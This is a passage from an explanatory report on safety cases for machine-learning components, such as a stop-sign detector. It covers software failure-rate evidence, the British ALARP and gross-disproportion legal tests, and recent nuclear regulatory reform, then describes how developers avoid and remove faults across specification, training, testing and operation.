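More effort also brings smaller and smaller gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, analysed the testing of a command and control system whose developers corrected a fault after every failure. After 40 failures, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimated mean time had risen to 1,054. Total test time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure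 had grown less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later corrections address faults that cause failures less often. These figures come from one system and one statistical model, although Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern consistently in their other work.

Corrections can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad correction can do. A list of corrected faults would grow by one entry whether the correction was good or bad. The only way they see to gain confidence in a correction is to run the software for a long time without the correction causing a failure.

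### From good process to low failure rate

Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between the good development practice set out in standards such as IEC 61508 and a low failure rate. The premises of an inductive argument make its conclusion probable but don't guarantee it, and they doubted that good practice made a low failure rate very probable. Compliance with a process gives people confidence that the developers worked carefully, whereas a failure rate describes how often a system fails. Anyone who argues from compliance to a particular rate has to explain why that confidence justifies it.

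DO-178B, a standard for civil aircraft software, sorts software into levels according to how serious its failure would be. Habli and colleagues quote its warning that development to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". They also quote Redmill, who wrote of IEC 61508 in 2000 that even good and carefully followed processes "do not necessarily lead to the achievement of the defined SIL" (safety integrity level). In 2001, McDermid found that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive.

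*Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) illustrates the problem by counting the checking objectives in DO-178B. It lists 57 objectives for software associated with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, 65 for 10⁻⁷ and 66 for 10⁻⁹. Only one objective is added between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, although the failure rate is a hundred times lower. The count understates the difference, since DO-178B also varies how independent the checkers must be, and one objective may involve far more work than another. Even so, nobody could derive the failure rates from the lists of objectives.

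The historical record is a better argument for these processes. Rushby knew of several incidents but no accidents caused by software developed under DO-178B. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) cites a tentative estimate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for avionics software that had prompted official safety directives. Careful development evidently can produce very reliable software. But the estimate comes from years of use after release, and Rushby suspects that the good record depends partly on conservatism and safety culture, which the standards do not specify. Littlewood and Strigini say that little is known about how much reliability each assurance technique adds. A developer of a new kind of component therefore cannot simply cite the record of older aircraft software as evidence that the component is reliable.

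The York criticism applies to people who treat good process as proof of a low failure rate. The two-branch structure does not require that inference, because developers argue for the failure rate separately. Habli and colleagues recommend an argument about the software product. Their example is a missile with two differently built software components that guard against premature launch. If the two are different enough, the second component directly lowers the probability of an accidental launch, while testing either one only raises confidence. They would keep the evidence about process to show that the test results are trustworthy, for instance because the testers were independent of the designers.

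Separating the claims does not help if the target failure rate is too low to test. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the argument that the target is met would lack direct evidence, and the argument that faults were avoided could not supply a failure rate. Rushby proposes linking the two through the probability that the software is perfect, meaning it will never fail in operation, since more checking plausibly makes perfection more likely. This is unlikely to help much with machine learning, where faults very probably remain.

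### Adams's data on rare faults

The gap is wider because removing more faults often does not mean fewer failures. Adams's 1984 figures on large IBM systems show why. Many of the faults were "5,000-year" faults, each expected to cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper puts their share at about a third, but Littlewood's 2005 talk puts it at more than 60 percent. Either way, a large share of the faults hardly ever caused a failure. Littlewood adds that the systems contained many thousands of these faults and were still acceptably reliable.

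A record of effort can be very misleading. Suppose a program contains a thousand faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and one fault that causes a failure every month. Together, the thousand rare faults cause one failure every five years. The monthly fault causes as many failures as 60,000 of the rare ones would. A team that removed all the rare faults but missed the monthly one would have an impressive record, but the program would still fail twelve times a year. If the team had corrected only the monthly fault, the program would fail once every five years.

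Newer figures support the same conclusion. Littlewood estimates that Windows XP, with 35 million lines of code, contained more than a million faults. Yet the mean time between Windows failures had risen to about 3,000 hours, from 300 with Windows 95 and 98, even though the system had become larger and more complex.

The places where developers find faults before release can be a poor guide to where faults will appear in use. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) report that, in two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules, almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in use. They suggest that testers may have examined those modules most thoroughly, though they had no data on testing effort. A long list of corrected faults could therefore reflect good testing, bad programming or both. Galinac Grbac,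 Runeson and Huljenić (2013) studied five releases of a telecommunications system and found that the distribution of faults across modules persisted from one test phase to the next. This does not contradict Fenton and Neil's result, which concerns the step from testing to use.

Jones cautions that Adams's data set is tiny, but it remains one of the few public sets that record how much people used the software. IBM knew this because it charged customers for machine time. All these data also come from conventional software. A gap in training data, such as the shortage of covered signs, may behave quite differently from a coding error, so we cannot assume that most gaps in a neural network's training are as harmless as Adams's rare faults. This is a further reason to measure the component's failures directly.

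### Is work beyond the target wasteful or endless?

Spending on safety beyond a well-chosen target can still be worthwhile, though an economist might object that such a target already balances safety against cost, so the money would do more good elsewhere. In the covered-signs example, suppose 100,000 cars each drive 300 hours a year and meet one stop sign an hour, which makes 30 million signs a year. Retraining would cost €50,000 and reduce the miss rate from 0.0008 to 0.0001, so the cars would miss 21,000 fewer signs a year. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a collision and one such collision in 100 causes a severe injury, as in the earlier invented figures, retraining would prevent 21 collisions a year and about one severe injury every five years, which few people would call a waste of money.

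Whoever set the target of 0.002 could not have taken this opportunity into account, because nobody yet knew that the component would have trouble with covered signs or how cheaply the developers could fix it. If the target had balanced the costs and benefits for this component, no such cheap improvement would remain, and the fault-avoidance branch would require little more work. The objection still has some force in Britain, where the law can require a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit is worth.

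The duty covers only what is reasonably practicable, so the work can end even though somebody can always think of one more thing to try. Suppose the next improvement to the same component would cost €20 million and halve the remaining misses. It would prevent 1,500 misses a year, and so 15 collisions over ten years, at more than €1.3 million per collision. The developers would have a strong case for refusing it. Nobody would expect them to hunt for each fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years, either. Developers can also monitor how much each round of work improves the component and stop when the gains become small.

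The worry is more serious when nobody knows what a measure achieves. Rushby asks, for example, what argument supports the demanding test-coverage criterion that DO-178B imposes on the most critical software. Without some idea of the benefit, neither developers nor reviewers can show whether a measure is worth its cost. A cautious company might then keep working after the effort has stopped helping, while a careless one might declare every expensive measure impracticable. A failure target at least limits the harm the careless company can do, because its component still has to meet the target.

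## What does "as far as reasonably practicable" mean in law and regulation?

In British law, a company that claims a safety measure was not reasonably practicable has to prove it. For example, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground route that miners used to get to work. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid or prevent the breach.

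The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of a travelling road had collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and need not make the sacrifice if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Asquith added that the owner has to do this before the accident. The widow won because the Coal Board had not met its burden of proof.

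The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the duty to employers throughout Great Britain. Section 2 requires them to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Section 3 requires them to protect anyone else their work may affect, to the same extent. Breaking either duty is a crime, and under section 40 the accused must prove that they could not reasonably have done more.

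The statutory duty to reduce risk is usually described as making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*.

The Fraunhofer group borrowed the phrase for AI components that may never come under the British Act. For a German carmaker, it is a standard to argue towards that no British court would enforce. But the writers of the safety case likewise bear the burden of proof in the fault-avoidance branch.

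### Two questions

*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025 edition), the guidance that the nuclear regulator ONR gives its inspectors, summarises the test as two questions: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do that?

To answer the first question for the stop-sign component, the developers would list the measures they could take: photographing more partly covered signs, retraining the model, adding a second camera, consulting a digital map or keeping the vehicle off certain roads. They would then have to adopt each measure or explain why its cost was grossly disproportionate. Showing that they had met their target would not answer either question. Showing that nobody had been hurt would not be enough either, because the duty covers risks that have never caused harm, provided the company could reasonably foresee them and can do something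 about them.

ONR wants companies to start with the safest option and work down. It prefers removing a hazard to reducing it, and it prefers reducing a hazard to controlling it. If a measure is too expensive to carry out in full, the company should consider doing part of it. Developers who could not afford to photograph covered signs all over Germany might still photograph them in the regions with the most overgrown roads.

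A safety measure can also create risks, such as when a device activates when it should not, an example ONR mentions. If the stop-sign component flagged more images as doubtful, the car would slow down unnecessarily more often, and another driver might run into the back of it. The developers would have to subtract this danger from the benefit of the extra warnings.

The word "gross" biases the test towards safety. If a measure would cost 1.5 times the monetary value of the harm it would prevent, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under the gross disproportion test the company would probably have to adopt it. No statute or court ruling fixes the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and ONR inspectors mostly judge this by argument instead of calculation.

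ONR holds all companies to the same standard regardless of their size or resources, so whether a company can afford a measure makes no difference. ONR does not state the reason, but an obvious one is that a carmaker's finances don't change the danger its vehicles pose to pedestrians. If solvency counted, the companies closest to bankruptcy could sell the most dangerous products. ONR does accept that a company's means and its need to set priorities can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble". This might excuse a small company for making improvements one after another, but hardly for leaving them out.

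### Three regions of risk

Weighing a risk against the expense of reducing it does not by itself limit how dangerous an activity may be. If every further measure is grossly expensive, a very high risk can be as low as reasonably practicable. British regulators therefore also ask whether people should have to live with the risk at all.

This question came up at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE's framework has three regions:

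- An unacceptable risk is too high even for people in the most dangerous occupations, such as offshore fishing and mining.
- A tolerable risk is one that society will put up with for the sake of certain benefits, provided that the risk is ALARP.
- A broadly acceptable risk is comparable to the everyday risks of crossing the road or travelling by train.

ONR turns these regions into nine numerical targets, each with a Basic Safety Level, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. For example, the safety level for the radiation dose to a member of the public from a site's normal operation is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, which is also the legal limit, and the objective is 0.02 mSv a year.

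The objective follows from two assumptions, which the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) sets out. HSE regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. The standard model of radiation harm, called linear no-threshold, assumes that each millisievert adds 0.005 percent to a person's chance of dying of cancer, however small the dose. The dose that carries a risk of one in a million is therefore

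0.000001 / 0.00005 per mSv = 0.02 mSv

By the same arithmetic, the safety level of 1 mSv corresponds to a yearly risk of one in 20,000.

Neither value determines whether a company has met its legal duty. ONR tells inspectors that a risk can be unacceptable even if the company has reduced it to ALARP, and broadly acceptable even if the company has not. The possible combinations are as follows.

| Risk | A further measure is reasonably practicable | No further measure is reasonably practicable |
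|---|---|---|
| Above the safety level | The company must take the measure, and ONR expects urgent action | The company has met its ALARP duty, but ONR may still stop the activity |
| Between the two values | The company must take the measure even though it meets the safety level | The risk is tolerable |
| Below the safety objective | The company must take the measure, but ONR will not usually press for it | The company has met its duty, and ONR turns to other matters |

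This table includes both of the problems that led Kläs and his co-authors to require two branches. The state-of-the-art sign recogniser that was still too unreliable for a car could go in the top right cell. The operator warning with an easy target belongs in the left-hand column, in one of the lower two rows. So British nuclear regulators had asked both questions about whole plants for decades before the Fraunhofer group asked them about AI components.

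In the bottom left cell, the company has a legal duty that the regulator will not usually enforce. The Taskforce wanted to change this.

### Relevant good practice

Most companies don't have to weigh every risk afresh, because many risks are familiar and it is clear which measures reduce them to ALARP. ONR calls these measures relevant good practice. They can be equipment, training, maintenance schedules or methods of analysis. A company that adopts them in suitable circumstances will normally satisfy the inspector without a detailed analysis.

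"Good" here means good enough to meet the legal duty. Best practice may be the highest standard anyone has achieved. ONR tells inspectors that best practice goes beyond what the law requires and that they should not normally consider it. Developers of a stop-sign component would not break the duty merely because a research laboratory had built a better one. But the standard for good practice rises as knowledge and technology improve, so a technique that only a laboratory could use this year may be good practice in a few years.

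ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first because they have a special legal status. The regulators' published guidance comes second, followed by other written sources, such as international standards and industry guidance, and then unwritten practices that are well established in an industry. No law requires a company to follow relevant good practice. A company may do something else if that also reduces the risk to ALARP, although ONR may ask for evidence that the result is equally safe.

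Good practice comes from experience with similar systems, so it offers less guidance on new ones. ONR treats it as only a starting point when the circumstances are novel or the risk is high. The company must then consider the possible measures and justify its choice from first principles. Much of machine learning is in this position. One well-established practice for ordinary software is to check that tests have exercised every branch of the code, but this reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers it learned from data. Practices that suit neural networks are recent and still changing.

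Practices from an older design can even do harm. The Taskforce gives the example of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which had its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as reactors of this type normally do. During ONR's assessment, some inspectors objected because Sizewell B had a lifting limit of 30 cm, which they regarded as relevant good practice. The limit may have been good practice at Sizewell B, but it was not relevant to the new reactor, which had a fundamentally different design. Some of the alternatives the inspectors suggested would have increased the risk, and one, a ramp, would have needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

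### The dispute over "gross disproportion"

The courts have not always included the word "gross". The Taskforce quotes an early ruling in which the test was only whether the time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate to the risk". *Edwards* made the test stricter by adding "gross". The House of Lords later discussed *Edwards* in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954) but left out "grossly", as a contributor to the safety professionals' forum thread *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949* points out.

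In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), the UK Supreme Court heard a dispute about knitting workers whose hearing had suffered from factory noise. The statute required an employer to show only that he had done all that was reasonably practicable. Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on those words, an added interpretation that he thought demanded more than Parliament had written.

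Lawyers disagree about whether this remark binds other courts. It is easier to treat as an aside because the case was about the Factories Act 1961, not the 1974 Act, and mainly about what noise level employers could regard as safe at the time. ONR's guidance of October 2025 still gives gross disproportion as the usual test and traces it to *Edwards* and later rulings.

The British government had set up the Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and at lower cost. In November 2025 it proposed replacing the test. Under new regulations, a measure would no longer be necessary just because its cost was not grossly disproportionate. The question would be whether the measure was proportionate, and the answer would depend on

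- the nature of the hazard,
- how likely it is,
- how much harm it could do and to how many people,
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure,
- any relevant policy guidance, and
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

The Taskforce also wanted ministers to define which risks are tolerable in the nuclear sector, and then direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. It considered fixing a dose below which a risk would always count as ALARP, but decided that a presumption was enough.

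In *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026, the UK government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle. Minhinick's *Building Our Nuclear Nation* observes, however, that the government will not carry out all of them exactly as the Taskforce proposed. On the gross disproportion test, for example, the government noted that no statute defines "grossly disproportionate" and promised to define it in legislation. The law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* summarises the plan in the same way. Defining the test is different from abolishing it, but a definition could keep, weaken or effectively remove the test's tilt towards safety.

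The government promised to consult on the definition by summer 2026 and hoped to finalise any changes by the end of the year. It also promised an independent panel of experts, which was to clarify by June 2026 what "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" mean in the nuclear sector. The government ruled out changing the legal dose limits, the linear no-threshold model or HSE's framework itself.

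### What happened after March 2026

In May 2026, the King's Speech announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave very little detail about its contents. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a barristers' analysis, suggests that the bill may have to amend the 1974 Act, or provide a power to do so, to give the new test a clear legal basis.

The expert panel was late. ONR (2026) was still waiting for its findings on 27 July, when it published a draft revision of its Safety Assessment Principles for consultation. (This is a different panel from the one in ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026), which Lord Vallance chairs and which oversees the reforms as a whole.)

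In the draft, ONR replaces the Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels". ONR intends the new name to show that the values are for inspectors to use in deciding where to direct their attention, and are not targets for companies. Once a site meets them, inspectors should not seek further improvements. ONR also proposes to raise several of the values, including those for the dose to a member of the public from normal operation (from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year) and the off-site dose from an accident (from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv).

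ONR justifies the figure of 0.1 mSv for normal operation by the doses around existing and modern plants and by how accurately such doses can be measured. On the calculation behind the old objective, 0.1 mSv corresponds to a yearly risk of death of five in a million, five times the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. ONR may still change the figure, since it intends to update this part of the principles once it has the panel's findings. It plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

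Britain had a new prime minister and chancellor by September, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). On 30 September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The government's clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days late. The same day, ONR announced a policy on relevant good practice. The policy emphasises that the concept is not part of the law and lets inspectors draw on good practice from other industries.

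Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, reported in November that the government still aimed to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, though delays remained a concern. For now, British nuclear companies still have to apply the gross disproportion test, knowing that ministers intend to redefine it.

### Arguments for and against the change

Much of the Taskforce's case concerns very small radiation doses. People in Britain receive about 2.7 mSv a year on average, 135 times the old objective for the public. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about 0.08 mSv, four times the objective. ONR intended inspectors to use the objectives to decide when to stop asking for more, but the Taskforce found that companies and regulators treated them as targets to meet. In one case, the designers of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor added expensive filters to its ventilation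 system, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

Such spending can also do harm elsewhere. The Taskforce calculates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Delaying the reactor therefore increases emissions and air pollution. ONR currently believes it has no authority to consider the need for decarbonisation, so an inspector who asks for another filter cannot take this harm into account. The government plans to change the law so that ONR can consider climate, national security and economic growth.

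These are good reasons to change how people apply the ALARP duty, but they do not show that the word "gross" caused the problem. According to the Taskforce, the filters were expensive and achieved next to nothing, and a company may refuse such measures under *Edwards*. The Taskforce also calls the alternatives to the fuel pool "grossly disproportionate". In both cases, the existing test would have led to the result the Taskforce wanted if somebody had insisted on it.

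The Taskforce says companies often do not insist because they expect an extra safety measure to take much less effort than an argument with the regulator, and new companies worry about their reputation. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue for proportionate earthquake protection in a new building. It saved about £94 million and nine months without any change in the law.

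A June 2026 meeting of about 30 senior practitioners from the major hazard industries and their regulators supports the same conclusion. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, nobody there argued for less regulation. Participants discussed how new requirements are added while old ones remain. A different legal test would not by itself remove any of these requirements.

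The argument from legal uncertainty is better. A company that relied on Lord Mance's remark could face a regulator that relied on *Edwards* in court, and neither could be sure of winning. Legislation could settle the matter by choosing a definition, but the uncertainty is no reason to choose a weaker one. The Taskforce also says that Britain is an outlier because other countries do not use the concept of gross disproportion, but Australian law does, as described below.

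There is also a good argument for keeping the requirement that a measure's cost must far outweigh its benefit before a company can refuse it. The company weighs the two and pays for the measure, while other people bear most of the risk. Estimates of the risk of rare accidents are uncertain, and the company benefits from low ones. If it could refuse any measure whose cost was slightly above its benefit, a small error in its favour would be enough to rule out a worthwhile measure. The margin for error matters even more with machine learning, where the failure figure can depend on expert estimates that are hard to check.

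The Taskforce's list of factors may not make the law much clearer, because it does not specify how much weight each factor should have. Companies and inspectors could disagree about the weights instead of the meaning of "gross". The last factor, whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity, would let the benefits of a project count against protecting the people near it. In 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), lawyers ask how far the reforms might weaken regulatory independence and established legal principles.

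The effects could reach well beyond nuclear power, because the 1974 Act applies to all employers. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, and the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers both make this point. The government says its definition would help employers in the nuclear sector and that any option must maintain the present level of protection for workers and the public. If the definition applied only to that sector, the same words in the same Act would mean one thing in a power station and another in a chemical plant. Applying it generally would avoid this, but chemical companies would then get a new test because of evidence about reactors.

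For a safety case with two branches, the proposed presumption about low risks would matter more than the word "gross". A company that showed a low enough risk would ordinarily no longer have to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable, so the quantitative branch would be enough to support both claims. This would save effort where hardly any risk remains to remove. It would also excuse a company that knew of a cheap improvement and did not make it, unless the regulator regarded that as a compelling reason to intervene.

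The presumption would also be only as reliable as the risk estimate behind it. Engineers can measure radiation doses around a working plant, but a risk estimate for software would often have to rest on a failure probability too low to confirm by testing. A developer could then use that estimate to justify not searching for faults, even though undiscovered faults might make the estimate wrong.

### Other countries and other wordings

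The British clause has survived a challenge under EU law. An EU directive requires employers to ensure the safety and health of workers "in every aspect related to the work", and allows member states to make exceptions only for unusual or exceptional events. The European Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave British employers a further exception. In 2007, in case C-127/05, the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's action, holding that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault and that the Commission had not shown that the British clause failed to meet the directive's requirements. The court did not endorse any particular ratio of cost to risk.

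Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 defines "reasonably practicable". It requires people to eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable and, where they cannot, to minimise them to the same standard. They must consider how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, what they know or ought to know about the hazard and the ways of dealing with it, and whether those ways are available and suitable. They consider cost only after that, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk". Much of this resembles the Taskforce's list, but the Australian Act keeps the gross disproportion test. A British definition could do the same, giving companies a clearer list of things to consider without making it easier to refuse a measure.

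The EU's Medical Device Regulation is worded more strictly, and the EU AI Act has its own wording. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as far as possible without adversely affecting the balance between benefit and risk. Cost does not appear in the definition. An earlier European edition of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, warned manufacturers that the ALARP concept includes economic considerations, which the European directives of the time did not allow.

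The difference would change what developers have to argue in the fault-avoidance branch. Suppose a company makes an AI component that looks for tumours in scans, and another round of data collection would cost €20 million and halve the number of tumours it misses. Under the British test, the company could refuse if that sum was grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. Under the medical device rules, it could not refuse because of the price alone. It could still refuse a change that caught a few more tumours but sent so many healthy people for unnecessary biopsies that patients were worse off overall.

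## How can developers of machine learning show that faults were avoided and removed?

A developer who claims to have done everything reasonably practicable has to say what "everything" includes. To answer this, Kläs and his co-authors divided the life of a machine learning component into five phases in 2021. During specification, developers decide what the component has to do and under which conditions. During construction they train it, during analysis they study its behaviour to improve it, and during testing they measure how often the finished version fails. Operation lasts from installation to retirement.

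Developers use different data in different phases and need it to have different qualities, so data has no phase of its own. Training, analysis and test data each have their own history, which runs alongside the five phases.

| Phase | Example of a fault | Evidence that remains | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody mentions signs covered by snow or foliage | Description of the scope, requirements, reviewers' comments | Both |
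| Construction | The training images include hardly any covered signs | Record of data checks and design decisions | Fault-avoidance |
| Analysis | Developers overlook a pattern in the misses | List of misses by cause, with the correction for each | Fault-avoidance |
| Testing | Wrong labels hide some misses | Count of misses on new, representative images | Quantitative |
| Operation | Germany changes the design of its signs and nobody updates the component | Records of warnings, failures and use outside the scope | Both |

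### Specification

A fault in the specification can affect both training and testing. Suppose the specification defines the scope as public streets in Germany but doesn't mention covered signs. The people who collect training images and the people who collect test images may both discard pictures of covered signs as poor photographs. The component would then pass its test but still miss covered signs on the road.

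Developers can guard against this by listing the conditions of use systematically. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) do this for their own stop-sign detector. They consider rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and obscured or damaged signs, each at three or four levels. For example, a sign can be unobscured, 10 percent obscured or 50 percent obscured. These levels give 1,728 combinations, and Paterson and colleagues want images of every combination that can occur in practice. Developers also have to justify the list, which they draw up with experts on the roads in question.

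The wording of a requirement can also be a fault. Paterson and colleagues require their detector to report a non-existent stop sign in less than 1 percent of frames. Hawkins (2025) writes in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British standards body BSI, that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that it must correctly report no sign in more than 99 percent of frames without a stop sign. But somebody could read this as allowing false detections in up to 99 percent of those frames. A colleague who had to write a test for each requirement would probably notice the problem.

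Specification supports the quantitative branch by defining the failure, the limit and the conditions of use, without which a failure probability is meaningless. It also supports the fault-avoidance branch, because clear requirements prevent faults in later phases. The reviewers' comments and the resulting changes are evidence that the developers looked for mistakes before training began.

### Construction and analysis

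During construction, faults can enter through the training data, the labels, the type of model or the settings that developers choose before training. Paterson and colleagues ask for four properties in the data:

- relevance to the place of use,
- accuracy of images and labels,
- balance between kinds of sign, and
- completeness across the listed conditions.

In their example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. They also find that too few images show heavy rain, so they add artificial ones.

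Artificial rain might not affect a neural network in the same way as real rain. Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of a camera system that finds the track ahead of a driverless train. They suggest that developers compare how well the network performs on real and artificial images, and which of its neurons respond to each. A large difference in either would be a reason to distrust the artificial images.

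For the stop-sign component, a second person could label every image without seeing the first person's labels, and a third could settle disagreements. This would catch slips but not a misunderstanding shared by both labellers. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that one person might label only the metal rails as "track" while another includes everything between and around them. They therefore want written definitions and a test of whether the labellers know them. The stop-sign developers would have to define, for instance, whether a sign counts when a hedge hides all but its edge.

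In analysis, developers run the model on images outside its training set and investigate why it fails. They can sort the misses by cause, such as foliage, glare, damage or distance, and record what they did about each. They can also tag the training images by condition to find conditions with few examples. Other methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's output. These might show that the model relies on the white line on the road as well as on the sign, and so is likely to fail where the line has worn away.

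Developers then return to the construction stage, collect more images or change the model, and analyse the new version. Paterson and colleagues want them to record the reason for each decision in a development log. In the fault-avoidance branch of the argument, this log can show which alternatives the developers considered, what each improvement achieved and why they stopped.

As Kläs and colleagues point out, neither phase can show that the component meets its failure target. The developers chose the model because it did well on the analysis images, and it will probably do worse on the road.

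### Testing and the separation of data

In testing, the developers count the component's misses on a representative sample of correctly labelled images that they have not used before. This count supports only the quantitative branch, because the test removes no faults from the component.

Developers need three sets of images because they fit a model to data in two ways. Training adjusts the model to the training images automatically. The developers then adjust it to the analysis images through their own choices, such as keeping whichever of 50 versions misses the fewest signs. Only images used in neither process can give a fair estimate of the model's performance.

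Suppose the component misses 180 of the 100,000 test images and so fails the test, which requires fewer than 149 misses. The developers retrain it on those 180 images, and the new version has no misses on the old test set. But if it has merely memorised the 180 images, it will still miss about 180 of the next 100,000 signs.

The test can also become unreliable even if the developers never retrain the component on its images. Suppose they have 1,000 versions of the component, each with a true miss probability of 0.002, and run them all on the same test set. Each version has a chance of just under 1 in 10,000 of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes could be almost 10 percent. Developers who kept that version and claimed a confidence level of 0.9999 would be far too confident.

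After a failed test, developers can add the old test images to their training or analysis data, but they need new images for the next test. They also have to allow for the number of tests. If they plan for up to three, they can keep the overall confidence level at 0.9999 by using about 0.99997 for each test.

The developers should assign all the images from one junction to the same set. If they divide the images at random, nearly identical pictures of the same sign could end up in both the training set and the test set.

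AMLAS, the York guidance that Paterson and colleagues describe, also uses three sets of data, but divides them differently. Developers train and tune the model on "development data", then choose between candidate models using "internal test data". In the 2021 model, both uses belong to construction and analysis. The chosen model is then tested on "verification data", which someone independent of the developers collects and manages.

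Paterson and colleagues want the verification data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. This is a good way to find faults, but it distorts the measured failure rate. In the earlier invented example, the component missed 8 percent of partly covered signs and no others, for an overall miss rate of 0.0008. If 30 percent of the verification images showed covered signs, the measured rate would be 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024, which is 30 times the actual rate.

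The case for a component would be strong if it met its target even on such images, provided the extra images were harder than average. Otherwise the developers would need to weight the results by how common each condition is, or test the component on a separate representative sample. If they used what they learned from verification to improve the model, as AMLAS allows, they would then need new images for the failure estimate.

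### Operation

New faults can appear when developers install the component. In the example by Paterson and colleagues, the car's small computer needs a compressed version of the model, which stores its learned numbers less precisely and may perform worse, so they repeat the verification on the car's own hardware. The stop-sign developers would have to do the same with their final test, because customers would use the compressed model and a failure figure for the uncompressed one might not apply to it.

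After installation, developers can collect images of missed signs for the next version and make the component warn the vehicle when its output is uncertain. These measures support the fault-avoidance branch. The quantitative branch also depends on operating conditions, because the test result applies only within the target application scope. Developers need to notice when people use the component elsewhere or when the roads no longer resemble the test images.

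Monitoring can also reveal failures that nobody had defined. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that is in clinical trials and clinical use. During deployment, a new hazard emerged when the system classified a case correctly but marked too little on its map of the tissue. A test that counted only right and wrong classifications would have recorded a success. The discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

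*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring whether the claims in the safety case still hold. For a system that detects people, an alarm could go off if it misses somebody in more than five successive frames. But a system can rarely detect its own misses. The stop-sign developers could look for places where the camera component reports no sign but the map shows one or the driver brakes for one. These checks would still not find signs that the map, the driver and the component all missed.

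### How can developers argue that nothing is missing?

An argument can cover all five phases and still leave out important measures. Its section on construction might describe the choice of model in detail but not mention how the developers checked the labels.

A catalogue of known safety concerns helps developers show that they avoided and removed faults. Schnitzer and colleagues start from a published list of concerns, such as inaccurate labels, artificial data and lack of robustness, and drop any that do not apply. They break each remaining concern down into goals and give each goal a requirement that somebody can judge as met or not met. For inaccurate labels, one requirement is that people review more than a chosen percentage of the labels. For a poor choice of model, the requirement might be that a chosen number of independent experts approve the reasons for the choice.

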